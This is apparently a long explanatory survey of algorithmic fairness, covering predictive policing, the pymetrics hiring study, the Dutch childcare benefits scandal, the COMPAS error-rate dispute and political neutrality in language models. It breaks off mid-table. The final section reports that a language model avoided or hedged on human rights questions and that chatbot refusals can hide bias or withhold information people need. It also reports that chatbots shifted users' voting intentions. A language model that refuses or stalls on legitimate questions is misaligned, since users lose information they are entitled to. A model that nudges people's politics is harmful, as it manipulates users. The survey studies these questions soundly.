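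The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't involve any predictions PredPol had made for a police department. The company told critics that its software used no data on race, which is a poor defence because the location of past arrests can carry much of the same information. Its better answer, reported in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, was that it didn't forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

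This answer leaves the problem in place for drug crime, but it might hold for forecasts of crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report. Ensign and colleagues' formula for this case shows that if residents' reports count for half of the data and accurately reflect crime, the district with the 11% rate ends up with about 54% of the patrols. The correct share is 52.4%, and without reports the district would get 100%.

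However, Lum and Isaac point out that residents' reporting of crime depends on how much their community trusts the police, and may be a bigger source of error than patrols. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on two Oakland districts, its forecasts also seemed vulnerable to feedback, even when the data included many reports from residents.

They propose correcting the records by discarding a larger share of the incidents that officers find in heavily patrolled places. If an officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B and finds one crime a day in each, the records will show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's and 10% of B's leaves nine of each, which matches the equal crime rates. In their simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true ratio of crime. But the method works only if officers sometimes visit B. If all the patrols go to A, as in the table, there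 are no new records from B to use in the correction.

### A hiring vendor with 156 employers

A company that sells software to many employers can create a disadvantage that none of its customers can see. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies one such vendor, pymetrics, using its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

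Applicants played up to 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. An applicant who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation. About 42% of applications scored lower, and a human was unlikely to consider them.

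American guidelines flag a selection process for possible discrimination if a group's success rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Taken together, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes. But the guidelines are meant to apply to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide large gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for jobs in finance. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

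| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.73 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.96 |

Bommasani and colleagues tested every position with enough data and found that 10.6% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed for Asian applicants. Almost 31% of Black applicants had applied for at least one position that failed for Black applicants. If the models for the failing positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

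The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The gaps may have arisen because each model learned to select people who resembled the employer's existing staff, but the study can't confirm this. It also has no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the gaps don't prove that the models assessed people inaccurately or that any employer broke the law. Most applicants did not state their race, so the true number of failing positions could be higher.

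### Rejected everywhere

The ten employers in Section 4 all switched to one program and then rejected the same people. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern among people who had applied for several positions. Of those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of failing, about 3% (0.42⁴) would have failed all four. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten, about 21 (4%) failed every time. That is a small sample, but at every number of applications, the researchers found more people rejected every time than chance would predict.

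This is partly because pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them again for other jobs. Somebody who played badly because of a headache would carry that result into every application for most of a year. Also, 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant could get exactly the same score at a second company.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening.

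This comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experimenters designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. If some people are less suited to most jobs, employers using separate methods will still tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding.

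The researchers had pymetrics score about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job, at least according to the models. But people can't apply for every job. When the researchers limited applicants to the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

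Each employer may have had a good reason to buy the software. A rejected applicant could get a fair hearing from any one of them and still have no real second chance, which is close to Sandy's situation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how rules, data and incentives combined to ruin thousands of families in the Netherlands. Dutch politicians had worried about benefit fraud since the 1980s and had steadily made the penalties harsher. The tax authorities applied these policies to a childcare benefit introduced in 2005. Parents who forgot a signature or paid their share of the childcare costs late could have to repay large sums immediately.

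In 2013 the authorities began using a model that scored applications for the risk of errors and partly updated itself. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and people who weren't got higher scores. Officials investigated the parents it selected and suspended their benefits. Officials couldn't see why the model had given someone a high score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authorities also had to show that fraud detection paid for itself through the money recovered from alleged fraudsters.

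These elements made one another worse. Suppose 10% of both Dutch and non-Dutch families make small mistakes on their forms, and the model selects 50 Dutch families and 150 non-Dutch ones. Officials will find about 5 Dutch families with mistakes and 15 non-Dutch ones. The unequal selection is an annoyance if the penalty is a letter asking for a signature, but if families must repay years of benefits, three times as many non-Dutch families as Dutch ones fall into debt. An office that counts the money it recovers will also see three times as much coming from non-Dutch families, and may conclude the model is working well.

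Some of this was intended, because somebody decided to include citizenship as a factor. Amnesty International calls that racial profiling and infers that the people responsible thought foreigners were more likely to cheat. But removing citizenship would only have changed which families suffered. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, some of whom lost their homes, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

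A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") that all three branches of the state had failed, in a hardened political climate. As recently as May 2026, a state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

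### Does this assume a disputed view of justice?

Calling all these cases "bias" may imply a political opinion. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) argues that when regulators or activists call an algorithm biased, they are also demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. It holds that people exercising power over others may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their will, like someone who demands that other people keep the Sabbath.

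The paper argues that most accounts of algorithmic bias fail this test because they presuppose egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Its main example is a program that detects a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Human graders catch 90% of cases. The program catches 97% in an ethnic minority and 100% in everyone else, so it helps both groups but creates a gap between them. An egalitarian will see something wrong with this, but someone who thinks justice only requires decent care for everybody may not.

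Suppose also that people in the minority often miss screening because they have insecure jobs and can't take time off. They make up 7.3% of the patients whom graders refer to a specialist, and with the program their share would fall to 7.1%. But the program would increase referrals overall, so for every 1,000 patients referred now, the number from the minority would rise from 73 to about 79. Lin and Chen's definition seems to count this as bias, since the program widens an existing inequality. Yet the program doesn't seem unjust to the six extra minority patients who would be referred.

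The paper also objects that these accounts treat any causal contribution to injustice as wrong. In its example, Taylor Swift benefits from prejudices about race and looks, and selling concert tickets increases the resulting inequality, but it doesn't follow that she shouldn't sell them. Similarly, a hospital that uses the eye program may not be responsible for the minority's working conditions.

This second charge mostly doesn't apply to Young and her followers. Young's point about Sandy was that people can produce an injustice together without any of them acting wrongly, and the paper itself cites her for this. Lin and Chen ask people who take part in an unjust structure to help change it, which is different from accusing them of wrongdoing.

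The charge of egalitarianism is harder to escape, because "undeserved" and "unearned" mean little until someone says what people deserve. But a critic can avoid the charge by stating a narrower standard. Bommasani and colleagues found that certain jobs failed the four-fifths test, which a libertarian can check as well as an egalitarian can. The paper replies that people in public debate will still hear "biased" as an accusation. That is probably true of headlines, but it is a reason to specify which standard a system has failed rather than keep quiet about the failure.

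The rule about reasonable disagreement also favours whoever is already using an algorithm. When reasonable views conflict, the least demanding one prevails, so a bank can keep using its algorithm as before. The paper applies its test to the critics' demands but not to the bank's conduct, even though a bank that refuses people loans has power over them too, and they might reasonably disagree with its decisions.

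The paper defines an algorithm as biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of justice, and its users have clearly shirked their responsibilities. If the eye program caught only 89% of cases in the minority, it would count as biased, since doctors would be giving those patients worse care than they get now. This standard is sensible for a serious accusation but too narrow for finding problems early. The Stanford researchers had no way to measure accuracy, so under this definition they could not have called the hiring models biased. Judging the Dutch case unjust requires no egalitarian premise, since hardly anyone thinks a state may take money from parents who are entitled to it and refuse to explain why.

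### Is anybody answerable?

Another complaint is that "structural" explanations excuse everyone from responsibility. A manager who can blame the structure has as good an excuse as one who can blame the algorithm. Lum and Isaac noticed the second excuse in policing, where a chief once had to justify sending officers to a neighbourhood and can now point to a computer. Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge that sceptics also see talk of structures as conjecture, with no agents and no causal mechanism.

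The sceptics are right to ask for a mechanism, and these cases have one. Anyone can check whether patrols determine which crimes get recorded, or whether two employers use the same model. If someone blames "the structure" but can't describe a mechanism, there is no reason to believe them.

Kasirzadeh, Himmelreich and Lim, and Lin and Chen all adopt Young's forward-looking view of responsibility, in which people who aren't to blame for an injustice can still have a duty to help end it. People can easily leave a shared duty to others, so it needs to be divided up. Lin and Chen therefore make separate recommendations for people in different social positions. In the Dutch case, ministers could have softened the repayment rules, and the tax authorities could have removed citizenship from the model and told parents what was wrong with their forms, none of which the parents could do themselves.

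People can focus on fixing an injustice and still blame those who did wrong. The philosopher David Estlund holds that every structural injustice involves some wrongdoing, even though many people who contribute to it do nothing wrong. For example, legislators who required racial segregation acted wrongly, but someone who later sold a house at a price shaped by segregation may not have. By the same reasoning, whoever included citizenship as a factor in the Dutch model may be more to blame than an official who later worked through the list it produced.

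Shared hiring software is the hardest case. An applicant rejected by ten employers may not know that all ten used the same vendor's software, and no employer can see what the other nine decided. The vendor has all the records, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to get data from vendors. But the agencies' powers under discrimination law cover traits such as race, sex and age, and the people the software keeps rejecting may not share any of these traits.

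## Can a fairness measure show that a system is neutral?

There are many fairness measures, and in 2016 a news organisation and a software company used different ones to reach opposite conclusions about the same program. Such conflicts make it hard to use a fairness measure to show that a system is neutral, which would otherwise spare auditors from reading its code or guessing at anyone's motives.

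### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe sold courts a program called COMPAS, which scores people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation obtained two years of the county's scores through a public records request. Its reporters counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, then checked whether police arrested that person for a new crime within two years.

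| Measure | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those with no new arrest, the share rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Of those with a new arrest, the share rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value (PPV) | Of those rated higher risk, the share with a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

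ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to be rated low-risk.

Northpointe relied on the third row. A higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this property predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

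Both sides were right about their own statistic. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which inflated the base rates and the predictive values. The mistake barely changed the two error rates, because one is calculated only among reoffenders and the other only among non-reoffenders. Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates was also large with a cutoff of 7 instead of 4, which some critics thought was too low. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

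### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's result made ProPublica's unavoidable. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

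FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a program has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

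A member of group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the program misses the same share of reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed while the predictive value was similar for both groups, the error rates could not all match.

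The designers can choose which statistic to leave unequal. If they want a false positive rate of 17% in both groups without changing the predictive value, the program has to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. If they match both error rates to group B's, a flagged person will have a 78% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two flagged people differently because of their group. Chouldechova thinks equalizing the error rates may sometimes be the best option.

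### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that report probabilities and don't flag anyone. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
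- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = (1 − p)x + py. Rearranging gives

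p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is when x is 0 and y is 1, because the right-hand side is then 0/0 and places no limit on p. Prediction is perfect in that case, since everyone who won't reoffend has a score of 0 and everyone who will has a score of 1.

Neither exception helps much in a courtroom. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and when base rates are equal, the theorem guarantees only that some score meets all three conditions, which might be a useless score that gives everybody the average risk. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the case is close to one of the exceptions. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer, so it is no reason to prefer people to programs.

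Some philosophers are looking for weaker fairness conditions that can be met at the same time. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes one called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and it is compatible with equal error rates. But equalising the error rates would leave the score uncalibrated, so the same number could mean different risks in different groups.

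### Which error to equalise

A judge who sees a higher-risk rating wants to know how likely it is to be right (the predictive value), while a defendant who has no intention of committing a crime wants to know the chance of getting that rating anyway (the false positive rate). In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) connect these two measures to different ideas of how a system should treat individuals. Under certain conditions, equal error rates amount to freedom from envy, and equal predictive values amount to freedom from prejudice.

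A company that offers one of these measures as proof of neutrality has therefore decided which error to equalise. In 2019 Idaho legislators tried to make that decision by law, but their bill requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups did not pass. If base rates differed between groups, the bill would have ruled out any imperfect tool whose flags were equally reliable across groups.

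The choice affects people's prison sentences. Suppose a judge gives everyone with a higher-risk rating two years in prison and everyone else one year. With COMPAS's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 1.45 years on average, and white defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 1.23, even though the judge applied the same rule to both groups.

### What the records are supposed to measure

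So far we have treated a new arrest as equivalent to reoffending. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that which fairness measure people choose depends on how closely they believe records like these match what they stand for. A test score, for example, is a proxy for ability, which nobody can observe directly, so people have to make an assumption about how well the score reflects it.

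One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are accurate, so it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly, even if one group does worse overall. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't really differ, so any gap in the records comes from how people were measured, and the groups should get similar results. A policy based on the wrong assumption does harm, either by passing on the skew in the records or by equalising the results of groups that really differ, which is unfair to members of the group that does better.

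*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies these assumptions to reoffending. Unequal recording can make identical groups look different, and it could explain the whole gap in Broward County. If 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffended, but the police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the records would show the same 51% and 39%. Some of the people counted as false positives would then have reoffended without being caught, so all the error rates in the table would be wrong. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem, and notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

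There is some evidence that unequal policing does not explain the whole gap. In the same county, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If both groups actually committed violent offences at the same rate, police would have to be 1.75 times as likely to catch a violent Black reoffender as a violent white one. For crime in general, the equivalent figure is 1.3 times. Yet researchers generally think that biased policing affects arrests for violence less than other arrests. So the two groups' reoffending rates probably do differ, though by how much is uncertain.

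Better data still might not settle the matter. Friedler and colleagues describe a second version of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. A college might accept that applicants from bad schools are less well prepared and still refuse to penalize them for it. That is a moral position about what colleges are for, so survey data can't refute it.

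### The case for one accurate score

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel think designers should estimate everyone's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to all, instead of trying to equalise error rates. Two people with the same risk would then get the same treatment, whatever their race.

They use the Broward data on violent crime to show what the alternative involves. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the best threshold for detention a 25% risk. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the paper's explanation only makes sense this way.) The court would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30%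 risk. If most violence happens within communities, Black neighbourhoods would also suffer more of it.

A false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose that 100 Black defendants would not reoffend and the court detains 40 of them, for a false positive rate of 40%. Prosecutors then start charging Black people with minor drug offences, adding 100 low-risk defendants, all of whom the court releases before trial. The rate falls to 40/200, or 20%, which looks better for Black defendants even though the new policy has hurt them. Corbett-Davies and Goel also deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same averaged score. The two races' false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guesswork.

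Accuracy sometimes requires information that many people would expect a neutral system to ignore. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, but men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A court that applied one cutoff to these scores would detain some women who were less dangerous than men it released. Wisconsin therefore uses separate risk tools for men and women.

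Corbett-Davies and Goel don't accept calibration as proof of fairness either. A bank might lend only to people whose risk of default is below 10%. In one mostly Black neighbourhood, half of the applicants have a risk of 4% and half have a risk of 20%. If the bank scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, it will give them all a score of 12% and turn them all down. The scores are calibrated, since 12% of these people would default, but the bank has refused loans to half of them even though their risk is below its limit.

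### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness at all. His argument uses an imaginary case in which everyone has a coin with its true chance of landing heads printed on it. The people are divided between two rooms, and a program predicts heads whenever the printed number is above 0.5. It pays no attention to which room anyone is in, and nobody could make a better prediction. With some invented numbers:

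| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Ten at 0.8, ten at 0.2 | Ten at 0.6, ten at 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predictive value | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Even though the base rates are equal, the program fails both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's and satisfies only calibration. But it would be strange to call it unfair to the people in room B, whose coins are simply harder to predict.

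Hertweck's *People are not coins* (2023) presents a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from data about other people who resemble the defendant in ways that somebody decided to record. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so a measure that is irrelevant to coins may still be required for predictions about people.

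Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It doesn't help a company defend a particular risk score, because it assumes that the program's scores match the true chances. In a real court, unequal error rates could mean that one group is harder to predict, or that the developers collected worse information about it.

### Hellman's defence of error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates a more modest role in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that Northpointe's statistic, predictive value, is the wrong kind of measure because it concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we should act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. She considers a difference in this ratio a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfair in itself.

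In COMPAS, the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs greatly between the two groups. Black defendants had 805 false positives and 532 false negatives, or about 1.5 to 1, while white defendants had 349 and 461, or about 0.8 to 1. The difference could reflect a decision that wrongly flagging a Black defendant was less serious than wrongly flagging a white one, but a single threshold can also produce different ratios when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. That is presumably why Hellman speaks of suspicion and not proof.

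This measure also avoids Chouldechova's problem. In her identity, the false positive rate depends on the base rate, but the ratio of false positives to false negatives is

(1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)/FNR,

and p does not appear in it. Groups A and B, with their different base rates, both have a ratio of 1 to 1 (200 to 200 and 120 to 120). So a system can have equal predictive values and equal ratios at the same time. But its false positive rates are still 40% and 17%, and a law-abiding member of group A may not be much comforted by the ratio.

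Hellman argues that making algorithms more accurate would reduce the unfairness, and that designers are wrong to assume the law always forbids using race to improve accuracy. Her opponents Corbett-Davies and Goel would also let designers use protected traits where these make predictions more accurate.

### Is accuracy the neutral default?

An accurate score with a common threshold is the best candidate for a neutral default. If two people have the same risk and the court treats them the same, it is hard to see how race has affected the decision. In Phillips-Brown's terms, this would be local neutrality about race, provided the score measures what it is supposed to.

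A system that applies a common threshold to every group would still not be neutral in other respects. People have to choose the outcome to predict and set the threshold by comparing the harm of different mistakes. Using a common threshold also means treating each mistake as equally bad, whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that some mistakes can be worse for one group, for instance if jailing its members does more damage to their community. They also accept that a bank might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run by setting different standards for different groups.

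In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias serve the decision-maker, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. If a bank lends to everyone with a default risk below 10% because riskier loans lose money, it may be neutral between Black and white applicants but not between applicants and shareholders. Kasy wants researchers to study instead how automated decisions change people's welfare. This would reveal effects that comparing error rates can't, though researchers would still have to decide whose welfare matters most.

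The strongest advocates of the accurate score don't call it neutral. In a later version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reject the search for a correct formal definition of fairness and ask people to recognise algorithms "as encoding policy choices". They compare diabetes screening, where patients mostly want the same thing and tests are practically unlimited, with college admissions, where places are scarce and people disagree about how much diversity should count. Using the same threshold for everyone may be uncontroversial in screening, but it can't resolve the disagreement about admissions.

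Recent work also gives reasons to doubt a system that passes a test its owners chose. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns against relying on a single figure when a group is small. If a group contains only 20 people who won't reoffend and the true false positive rate is 30%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 10% to 50% by chance, so an auditor might accuse a fair system or clear an unfair one. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and sometimes show that there is too little data to tell.

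A system can also get equal results by treating people unequally. Suppose a hiring program takes two points off women with a gap in employment and adds two for women with a degree. If the adjustments cancel out, men and women will get interviews at the same rate, but a woman with a gap and no degree will lose two points because of her sex. Ferrara proposes calculating how much each fact contributed to each person's score, then training a second program to guess the person's group from those contributions. If it guesses better than chance, the first program is treating the groups differently. This doesn't show that the treatment is wrong, since Wisconsin's separate tools for men and women would presumably fail the same test.

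Finally, some complaints about a system don't compare groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* calls these non-comparative complaints. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, makes one using the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just society treats its members as free. Schultz asks how a court treats someone as free when it denies them bail because a program predicts a 75% chance that they will flee. Human judges were making predictions like this long before COMPAS, so the objection may be to detaining people on a prediction, whoever makes it. Schultz answers that a judge can have other reasons and explain them to the defendant, but a judge who only repeats the score might as well not be there. Equalising every error rate between groups would not answer this complaint.

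## Can a language model be politically neutral?

A bail score predicts something that will either happen or not, so auditors can at least count its mistakes. No later event will show whether a chatbot wrote fairly about immigration, so anyone who tests a language model for political slant has to compare its answers with some idea of a fair answer, and people disagree about what is fair.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

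Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no AI system can achieve it:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political views too.
- Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
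- Nobody can confirm that a system is neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.
- People choose the training data and rate the answers, and they have biases of their own. Chance also plays a part in how a model writes, so even one that is balanced on average will sometimes produce a slanted answer.

Some of these reasons are better than others. The point about moderate views applies to a chatbot that recommends compromises. If one party wants a fuel tax of 50p and another wants 70p, a chatbot that answers "60p" has taken a position, but one that explains each party's reasons has not proposed any rate. The fourth reason shows only that neutrality is hard to verify. A model could still be neutral, just as a coin can be fair even if nobody has tossed it often enough to know.

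The argument from silence is about effects. Suppose a company makes its chatbot decline all questions about candidates to avoid getting facts wrong. The policy may help incumbents, whom voters already know. But no political value shaped the policy, so the chatbot could still have what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality about politics.

The first reason is the hardest to answer. A chatbot could describe a party that wants to abolish elections as fairly as it describes the others and leave the user to decide between them, but that party rejects the idea that users should decide such things for themselves. The chatbot can't be neutral about that idea. It may still be neutral about fuel tax, where both parties to the dispute accept that voters should decide. Fisher and colleagues concede that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

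They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and conclude that developers should try to approximate it.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques at three levels. The output level is a single answer, the system level is the pattern across all of one system's answers, and the ecosystem level is all the AI systems that people use.

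| Level | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not get information they need |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can suggest an answer |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
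| Output | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The answer can still sway people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | It can't adapt to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own politics | It reinforces what people already think |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
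| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different slants compete | People may be confused by contradictory answers |

Refusal can hide a bias, even though it looks like the safest of these options. If a chatbot refuses to write jokes about one party's leader but writes them about the other's, no single refusal is slanted, so only someone who compares many requests will notice the bias. Refusal can also do harm, for instance if members of a minority ask what their legal rights are and get no answer.

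A subtler problem with avoidance is that stating a fact can sound like taking a position. If a model is asked how much of the budget should go to schools and answers that the current share is 30%, readers can easily take it to mean that 30% is the right share.

Uniform neutrality requires a model to give the same information about registering to vote in a liberal state as in a conservative one, and to use a similar tone when discussing Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A model could meet the tone requirement by praising both presidents or by insulting both, so uniformity doesn't guarantee that any single answer is balanced.

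Reflective neutrality requires a model to give each person an answer that matches their politics, so the model can't also give everyone the same answer. Neutrality is an odd name for this. A newspaper that printed a left-wing front page for left-wing readers and a right-wing one for the rest would be popular, but few people would call it impartial. Fisher and colleagues think the technique helps users get what they want, but they don't credit it with fairness.

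For system transparency, they suggest a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's economic and social leanings separately, along with likely sources of bias such as its training data and the make-up of the team that built it. Countries would need different labels. The labels would help people choose a model, but studies have found that a model can influence people's political decisions even when they know it is biased.

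The team also tested models of the time. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) summarises the results for ten models, of which the open-source ones generally showed more political bias. The researchers wanted models to present several views on ordinary political questions, but to answer directly on 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of the human rights questions and avoided another 16.7%, which the researchers counted as too cautious.

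Most readers will probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't treat slavery as an open question. But somebody had to decide to treat human rights as settled and taxes as open to debate, and a government that rejects parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would have decided differently.

### Asking both sides

Stray would take some of these decisions away from developers. Under Stray's standard, "maximum equal approval", the best answer on a controversial topic is the one that the most people on each side would approve of, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Stray compares this standard to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

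People don't have to agree with the answer. They only have to say whether it represents them fairly, and a survey can measure that. Suppose a developer has three possible answers to a question about immigration:

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 85% | 75% |
| Answer C | 95% | 40% |

If approval has to be exactly equal, A wins even though both sides prefer B. No one would want that result. Stray also describes the procedure as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. On that reading B wins, because approval of B is at least 75% on each side.

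A simpler proposal is that chatbots shouldn't change anyone's mind about politics. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several language models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Developers could train a model to have no such effect, but Stray points out that this would mean training it to stop people changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good arguments or lying. Whether the shift towards Biden shows bias therefore depends on whether the models persuaded people with good arguments or by leaving things out.

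### When one side has its facts wrong

Human activity causes climate change, but many people doubt it. Fisher and colleagues mention the question of whether it does as a difficult one for a fixed set of rules.

Refusing to answer would leave the user ignorant of something scientists know. Reasonable pluralism gives the right result only if the developer has already classed the doubters' view as unreasonable. Otherwise, the model will present a false claim as a respectable alternative, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism".

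Stray's survey might make things worse. Here are some invented results:

| | Approval among people who accept the science | Approval among people who doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Says that humans are the main cause, and explains why some people doubt it | 90% | 35% |
| Presents the question as open | 55% | 60% |

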